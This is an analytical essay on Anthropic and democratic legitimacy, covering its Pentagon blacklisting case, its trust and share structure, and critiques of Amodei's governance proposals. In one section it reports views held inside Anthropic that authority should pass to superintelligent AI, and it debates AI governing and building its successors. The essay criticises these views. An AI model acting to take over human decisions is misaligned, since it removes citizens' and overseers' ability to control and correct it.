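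In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. Lin accepted that the department could buy AI from anyone it liked, but wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

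The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

In September the court ruled 2 to 1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to switch Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use old versions forever. On this reading, a company that openly trained its next model to refuse to spy on Americans could count as a supply chain risk, even if its intentions were good.

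Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to target deception and sabotage, and that an openly stated restriction was neither. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

A federal appeals court ruling allows the Pentagon, for now, to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive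 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Should a company set limits on an army?

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The principle is a good one, whatever his motives, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Anthropic's two limits may be wise, but another company's might not be, and companies that supply technology a military depends on could follow their own foreign policy. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet.

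Amodei agreed. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Anthropic had set two narrow limits in advance, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found them unacceptable. Setting limits in advance is an important difference from the Starlink case, in which Musk made his decision about a specific attack. But the December proposal for real-time exceptions blurs that difference, because a general would have to call the company for permission during a particular operation.

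Anthropic's case is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. The law still allows agencies to buy Americans' data in bulk. A government could therefore accept "all lawful uses" in good faith, a phrase that sounds democratic because it leaves the limits to the law, and still carry out much of the surveillance that Amodei fears. On weapons, Anthropic mostly argued that AI was not yet reliable enough, which becomes a weaker argument as AI improves. Amodei's more lasting worry is that a few people could control an army of drones, which would be a danger even if the drones worked perfectly.

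Elected officials should set these limits, and Congress can do so as well as the president and his appointees. It could ban domestic mass surveillance with AI and set conditions for autonomous weapons, and courts could enforce both. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for such laws, though it can be useful until they exist. When an operation needs only a few people's cooperation, each refusal matters more, and the company that supplies the AI may be one of the last parties able to refuse.

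A company's refusal does little to restrain a government if another supplier agrees. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the government cut Anthropic off. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Anthropic did attract unusual support in the dispute, with employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute all backing briefs on its side. But the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford to refuse.

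### Can Anthropic restrain itself?

Amodei writes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He suggests these companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. His main example of a stronger check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders whose job is to hold the company to its mission.

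The Trust's power comes from its right to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch before the share offering. The Trust's chair is Neil Shah, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant, and the existing trustees would choose who filled it.

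The seven founders, including Amodei, also strengthened their position. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and lets them elect the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale.

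The Trust fully controls only three of its four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board, so it lacks a clear majority. The founders control another three. If the trustees appoint the director in the remaining seat, or dismiss them without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can withhold its approval. In a serious conflict, Anthropic's employees could therefore decide who fills that seat.

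OpenAI's experience suggests that employees might side with their chief executive against the board. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to defy their founders, but many of them own shares and would lose money if the Trust slowed the company down.

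The arrangement does protect Anthropic from its investors. They can't vote the founders out, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they would struggle to sue its directors for putting safety before profit. Anthropic may need that protection. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

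The Trust offers much less protection against the founders, and hardly any to the public. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from before the offering, loops (2026) points out that the agreement governing the Trust is secret, and presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. If so, the founders' votes could matter in that decision too. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions.

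The trustees also know the people they oversee. Amodei thanked Shah and Fontaine for comments on the June essay in which he cited the Trust as a check on his company. He also thanked Vas Narasimhan, a director the Trust had appointed. Asking them for comments is not improper, but people who comment on a chief executive's drafts would find it harder to dismiss him than strangers would.

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives also applies to the trustees, whom voters didn't choose and can't remove. Congress could at least require Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and report every time the trustees overruled management or the employees overruled the trustees. Outsiders could then judge whether the Trust restrains anyone.

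## Do citizens govern in this vision, or are they governed better?

Laws like the ones Amodei proposes could stop a government from using AI against its citizens, but they would not give citizens more say in its decisions. He hopes AI will make government fairer, more reliable and more respectful of rights. A government could improve in all these ways while its citizens had less and less say in running it.

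### Two grounds for accepting a government

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for accepting a government's decisions. A decision has input legitimacy when citizens have voted, campaigned and argued, and the decision reflects what they want. It has output legitimacy when it solves their problems. A town's vote to keep its slow old bus service has input legitimacy, even if the decision is poor. If an appointed manager instead brings in a better service without asking anyone, that decision has only output legitimacy.

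In Scharpf's account, a kind dictator would not be enough, because rulers also need a reason to keep producing good results. Elections and independent courts help to supply one.

The American philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not give anyone a right to rule. One can always reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows what her neighbour should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Governments force people to obey, so Estlund thinks they need a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. But he also thinks results matter, and that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would.

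If an AI's bridges always stood up, everyone could agree that it knew how to build bridges. But no such test could show whether the government should have spent the money on a hospital instead, because that depends on what people value.

In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to government by algorithm, which he called "algocracy". He worried that people would be unable to follow the reasoning of the systems that governed them, and so could neither take part in decisions nor challenge them properly. He considered two responses, which were to resist such systems or to keep them and help people understand and review them. He was pessimistic about both, because he thought the systems would be too useful to give up and too complicated for reviewers to follow.

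If interpretability advances as Amodei hopes, it would address some of Danaher's worry by letting a citizen learn exactly why an AI cut her pension, but she would still have had no say in the cut.

### Who decides in each proposal

In the 2024 essay, Amodei seldom says who would be in charge of the systems he describes, so several entries below give the most natural reading of a short passage. The last two entries come from the essay's sections on poverty and work.

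| Proposal | Who decides | Who is on the receiving end | Can citizens contest it or withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente strategy | Democratic governments, working closely with AI companies | Rival states, and countries offered a share of AI's benefits | Voters in the coalition can change their government; other countries can decline and lose the benefits |
| Uncensored AI for people under dictators | Democracies and companies supply it; each person chooses whether to use it | Authoritarian governments and everyone living under them | A person can ignore the AI but can't withdraw from an uprising |
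| AI advice for judges | The judge, and whoever chooses and instructs the model | Defendants and litigants | They can appeal; defendants can't withdraw |
| Monitoring police and courts for rights violations | Whoever sets up the monitor and investigates its alarms | Police, judges and the people they deal with | They can complain if someone independent will listen; they can't withdraw |
| Finding common ground | Citizens contribute; organisers choose the question; officials choose whether to act | Everyone affected by the resulting policy | Participants can criticise the drafts or leave |
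| Assistant for public services | The law sets the entitlement; each citizen chooses whether to use the assistant | People who need a service | Yes, if human staff remain available and there is a right of appeal |
| "AI finance ministers and central bankers" | A government chooses to adopt them; AI then makes or shapes economic decisions | The population of a poor country | Only where voters can remove the government |
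| AI systems that share out income (one of several possibilities he lists) | AI systems, using a judgement "ultimately derived from human values" | Everyone | He doesn't say |

Only the proposal on finding common ground gives citizens a role in public decisions. The assistant for public services gives them more control over their own affairs, which is valuable, but it is the kind of control a customer has. Most of the other proposals would improve what governments do for or to people.

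Some of Amodei's proposals don't need to give citizens more say in government. A defendant wants an impartial judge rather than a popular one, and liberal democracy exists partly to protect people from majorities. The more serious gap is that "Peace and governance" never mentions elections, parties or parliaments, the institutions through which citizens decide what their government should do. Amodei considers how AI could make courts less biased, but doesn't ask how it could make legislatures more responsive.

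He also tends to treat public decisions as obstacles. In the essay, he lists the behaviour of governments among the "constraints from humans" that hold intelligence back. He expects intelligence to find ways round such limits over time, within ethical bounds, for example by helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* replies that people have had creative ideas for reforming American healthcare and defence procurement for decades, and that political will is lacking. If so, more intelligence may not produce the political will that reform needs.

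Some of those constraints are also choices made by voters' representatives. A rule about drug trials may be wasteful, and patients may die because of it. But a company that moves its trials to a jurisdiction with looser rules avoids having to persuade the public that the rule is wrong.

Arena Magazine also responds to the essay's title, which Amodei took from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", by asking whether people want machines to watch over them at all. It would prefer to treat AI as a tool for human ambition. The same question arises with Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, a novel Amodei discusses at the end of the essay. It is about the Culture, a rich and tolerant society. Amodei praises the Culture's values and calls its principles "not unlike" his own, but he doesn't mention that in Banks's books, superintelligent machines called Minds run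 nearly everything in it. Its people can vote on major questions and leave if they dislike the result, but they couldn't run their society without the Minds.

### Economic policy and people who opt out

Other passages in the essay suggest the opposite. Amodei doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could gather the scattered knowledge that market prices reflect. In a footnote, he compares an economy to a chaotic system that people have to manage mostly in a decentralised way. He adds that governments will not, and should not, turn over their economic policy to such an AI "even if it could do so". The footnote concerns whether planning would work, but he objects to handing over policy even if it would. He gives no reason for this objection, though Estlund's argument would supply one.

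Yet in the same part of the essay he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed the 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He distinguishes this from planning a whole economy. The East Asian planners used a few key policies, such as promoting exports. Democracies already delegate some economic decisions, including interest rates, to unelected central bankers. But a parliament can change a central bank's mandate, question its governor and understand the answers, and a finance minister, unlike a central banker, also chooses whom to tax.

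South Korea and Taiwan, two of the fastest-growing of those economies, were dictatorships for most of their rapid growth. Their governments had plenty of output legitimacy but very little input legitimacy. Both countries later became democracies, as Amodei's theory of development predicts, but their example doesn't show that an elected government could give experts control of economic policy and still keep voters in charge.

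Amodei acknowledges the problem when he asks how governments in poor countries could come to adopt AI policymakers "while respecting the principle of self-determination", and he expects some to be sceptical. But in a country without free elections, the government's consent is little evidence that its people consent.

Amodei shows the same mixture of respect and impatience towards individuals who refuse AI. He worries that the people least able to make good decisions will reject the technologies that would help them decide better, fall further behind in a vicious circle, and become a "dystopian underclass". He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them. He would instead try to improve their understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, and he expects most to eventually accept AI, as people usually have with new technology.

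This protects the important right to refuse, but it treats refusal as a mistake that education can correct. Someone might fully understand an AI treatment and still not want it, or might object to the company that sells it. If the teacher is an AI as persuasive as today's best models, explaining becomes hard to distinguish from overcoming resistance.

Amodei worries less about individuals refusing a technology than about societies refusing it. He observes that people mostly adopt consumer and health technologies in the end, while the technologies that societies hold back, such as nuclear power, are usually matters of "collective political decisions". Elsewhere in the essay, he cites nuclear power as an advance limited by regulation or misplaced fears. He may well be right that countries should have built more reactors, but democracies were also entitled to restrict nuclear power, and some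 of Amodei's critics think they should be able to restrict AI too.

### Did anyone ask the public?

Lovely (2026), a journalist, argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build AI that can replace human workers. He says Amodei and a few others have already made that choice for everybody, leaving the public only the chance to comment. He writes: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He asks Amodei whether the public of any country would choose to build a technology meant to replace its own labour, and whether a citizens' assembly or a referendum would ever permit AI to build its own successors.

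On this view, consultations like Anthropic's public exercise on Claude's constitution are little more than market research, because they ask people how they would adjust the product and leave the company free to ignore the answers. Lovely also points out that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that society must have a say in how people use AI, which is less than a say in whether companies build it. In February, Amodei had suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today "because the legislative process is so slow".

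Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, makes a related case in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. AI companies promise that democracy will flourish once superintelligence exists, yet they did not ask the public whether it wanted superintelligence. Torres calls this tyranny and quotes a friend's rule for designers: "You cannot design for. You must always design with." Torres argues that a fertiliser company would not be free to keep developing a compound it said might kill everyone in North America, and that AI executives predict worse. Even people who decline to use chatbots, Torres adds, will have to live in a labour market and on a planet that AI has changed.

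Torres supports the claim about public opinion with surveys. In a 2026 Pew study, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. According to Glassdoor, the share of American employees with a favourable opinion of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. These surveys are good evidence of unease but weaker evidence that the public would vote to end AI research, as Torres expects. People can be worried about a technology and still want it, particularly if they expect it to cure a disease they have. In 2025, Amodei said he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Torres presents this as a 25% chance of AI killing everyone, but Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction.

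One reply is that democracies don't normally vote on inventions. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and a country where people needed the majority's permission to build something new would be less free. Elected legislatures could have stopped AI development and have chosen not to. But the freedom to invent has limits when an invention endangers other people, which is why new medicines and nuclear power stations need approval. Since Amodei believes that AI could threaten humanity, he can't easily appeal to that freedom.

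Amodei's plan to let the government block dangerous models, which The New Republic describes in a hostile article, counts against Lovely's claim that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position. But the government could use that power only against the four dangers he lists. It couldn't block a model because most citizens thought it would take their jobs or simply didn't want it, and those are the reasons Lovely and Torres expect the public to give.

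The result of a vote would also depend on its wording. Many people would answer yes to "Should every country stop building such AI?" but no to "Should we stop while China continues?" Amodei answers only the second question in his argument for the entente. A vote in one country would leave out most of the people whom AI will affect, but it would include far more of them than a decision by the executives of a few companies.

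The slowness of politics can support either answer. In June 2026, Amodei compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a wise old tree who needs a whole day to say hello. If legislatures are too slow to govern AI, companies will make most of the decisions for now. But that slowness is also a reason to slow AI down until the public can decide. Amodei has begun to argue for slowing it down too, on grounds of safety.

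### When the economy no longer needs everyone

Citizens have always had sources of power besides their votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to keep these people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments lose that reason, even without an AI rebellion or a coup. Those who profit can then spend the money to change the laws and culture that might have protected everyone else.

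If people produce everything in a country, a one-day general strike stops the economy for a day. If AI produces 95% of the output, a strike by every human worker stops only 5% of it. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government no longer has to respond quickly.

According to a summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* on the website of Longport, a brokerage, Amodei accepts the argument that democracy ultimately relies on the economy needing the whole population, and thinks extreme concentrations of wealth could weaken the bargain between citizens and the state. He compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of American GDP. The richest people have already passed that share, and he expects AI to create personal fortunes of well over a trillion dollars.

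This is a problem for his whole 2024 vision, in which AI eventually becomes so cheap and capable that most people may have nothing to contribute to the economy. Amodei says that nobody has yet worked out a good replacement for the present system, and lists possibilities including a large universal basic income and the AI economy at the bottom of the table. Both could make people comfortable, but neither restores their ability to withhold something that the powerful need. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 the governor halved it. The residents could not retaliate by refusing to produce oil, though they could still vote.

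It is unclear how much power votes give citizens who have no economic leverage. Pensioners produce little, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to upset them. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a democracy with strong institutions may be able to survive when its citizens lose one kind of leverage. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, officials, teachers and engineers, and powerful AI could replace them in most of those roles.

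If Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are right, good results can't replace participation for long. A government that no longer needed its citizens might keep running excellent hospitals out of decency or habit, but the citizens would have little power to make it do so.

### The November 2026 dispute

These questions became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described why some people inside Anthropic favour handing authority to superintelligent AI. They reasoned that if AI had proved better than humans at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping humans in control would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong. They compared it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also mentioned a slide, several years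 old and revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Estlund's distinction applies to the car argument. Accident statistics are a good reason to allow self-driving cars and to buy one, but they don't give the cars' software or its manufacturer the authority to take away people's driving licences. Only a legislature can do that, and it might reasonably decide to let people keep driving because they enjoy it and the risk is small.

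Mills also collected Amodei's own remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depended on. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives had already objected to the general idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all "agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

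In his reply the same day, Amodei refused to trade legitimacy for efficiency or security. Castro reports that he compared the question to the old argument about autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. He plainly rejected good results as a substitute for citizens' participation, which goes further than anything in the 2024 essay.

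He then distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the handover of government to AI "a terrible idea". His view was "mixed" on handing over tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said automating such tasks could save lives and make people richer, but some automation might have to slow or stop so that workers could adapt. He also wanted limits on AI that builds more powerful AI. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the post, he said people may want to keep doing some things themselves even where AI does them better, so that they still understand and control important matters. He wanted society, governments, companies and individuals all to take part in such decisions.

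Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control" while selling products that automate as much as his do. He has a point, because Meta and OpenAI are also trying to build superintelligence. But The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his own earlier remarks, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. He said there should be a line for AI that builds AI, but he didn't say where it should be.

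Most of his earlier remarks fit the distinction. Controlling a car's brakes is a task, and an AI that runs a laboratory has authority over a workplace rather than a country. The AI finance ministers fit poorly, and an AI economy that decided how much income each person deserved would be governing in any ordinary sense of the word. Amodei listed that economy as a possibility with many problems and did not recommend it, but by the standard he set in November, he should now reject it.

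### A benefits decision and a prison sentence

The distinction is clear for cars and cancer drugs because success is easy to recognise and somebody else sets the goal. Much of what governments do is harder to classify.

Suppose a law pays £5,000 a year to people who are too ill to work. An AI that checks whether an applicant lives in the country is doing a task. To judge whether someone is "too ill", it has to decide how much pain a person should put up with at work, which isn't specified in the law. Each of these decisions is also a task, but together they amount to a policy. If a million people apply, the AI might score each from 0 to 100 for how ill they are and pay everyone who scores 60 or more. If 40,000 people score between 60 and 64, raising the threshold to 65 saves the government £200 million a year. Parliament would expect to debate a cut of that size, but a software update could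 make it without anyone having intended it.

Human officials also make policy this way. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the everyday choices of welfare workers, teachers and police officers add up to the policies that people actually live under. Thousands of these officials each apply their own thresholds, which no minister can see. An AI's threshold could be a published number that a legislature could debate and change. This would increase democratic control over welfare, but if a contractor supplied an AI that the legislature could not inspect or change, even the little control that existed before would be lost.

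An AI that recommends sentences has to balance punishment, deterrence and mercy. Recommending a sentence looks more like a task than an act of government, because the judge makes the decision, but if judges follow the AI in 95 cases out of 100, whoever set that balance has governed in nearly all of them. The balance matters because imprisonment is one of the most severe things a government can do to a citizen. A more impartial AI would make sentences more equal, but it wouldn't make the balance any more legitimate.

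Since 1987, American federal judges have used sentencing guidelines drawn up by a commission. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can reject their changes. The guidelines were binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Many people think they are too harsh, but anyone can read them and find out which politicians are responsible for them. An AI recommendation would need a similar chain of responsibility from the model back to the voters.

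Whether an AI is "governing" depends less on the kind of decision than on whether people can control and challenge it. Someone voters can remove should set the standard the AI applies. The person affected should be able to get reasons and appeal to someone with the power to change the result. The public should also be able to take the job back from the AI. A self-driving car easily meets these conditions. The benefits system meets them if the threshold is public and appeals work. The sentencing system meets them only if judges depart from its advice when they disagree. An AI finance minister might meet them on paper, since a parliament could vote to switch it off.

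Switching AI off would be harder if, after twenty years, nobody in the treasury remembered how to write a budget. Amodei's remark about keeping some activities for humans matters most here. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand what is happening in finance, politics or science. People would still have the legal right to overrule AI, but they wouldn't know when to use it. To avoid this, a government might have to pay people to do work that AI did better, much as airlines have pilots practice flying by hand.

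### Joint oversight by elected governments

Amodei has gone furthest towards accepting democratic control of his own company in a CBS interview in September 2026, part of which Lovely reproduces. Jo Ling Kent asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, "to the right combination of governments". When she asked whether that meant handing over the company, he drew back and spoke of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and his company's recent dispute with the Pentagon had given him reason to think so.

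Lovely is unimpressed because Amodei said this would be "the work of years" but also believed that powerful AI could arrive as soon as the following year. In the meantime, Anthropic would keep making the decisions. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in its use. The comparison is harsh because Claude, unlike a bomb, does a lot of ordinary useful work, but Amodei himself has compared an AI lead to overwhelming military superiority.

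Joint oversight would make abuse by one country harder, and it would be a large improvement on oversight by a company's founders and trustees. It would also weaken voters' control over decisions. Scharpf developed his two kinds of legitimacy to explain this problem in the European Union, where elected governments make many decisions together. A voter who dislikes a joint decision can help remove only one of the governments behind it, and that government can blame the others. If Canada and nine other democracies approved a model that most Canadians opposed, Canadians could replace their government and still have the model. People in countries outside the group could not vote out any of the governments that approved it.

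The members could reduce the problem by letting each one refuse a model within its own borders, and by requiring each national parliament to vote before the group permitted AI to build its successors without human supervision. National vetoes would fit Amodei's view that members of his coalition should keep authority over their own affairs. Parliamentary votes would give the public something close to the choice Lovely asks for. The votes would be slow, and Amodei would have to accept that some parliaments might vote no.
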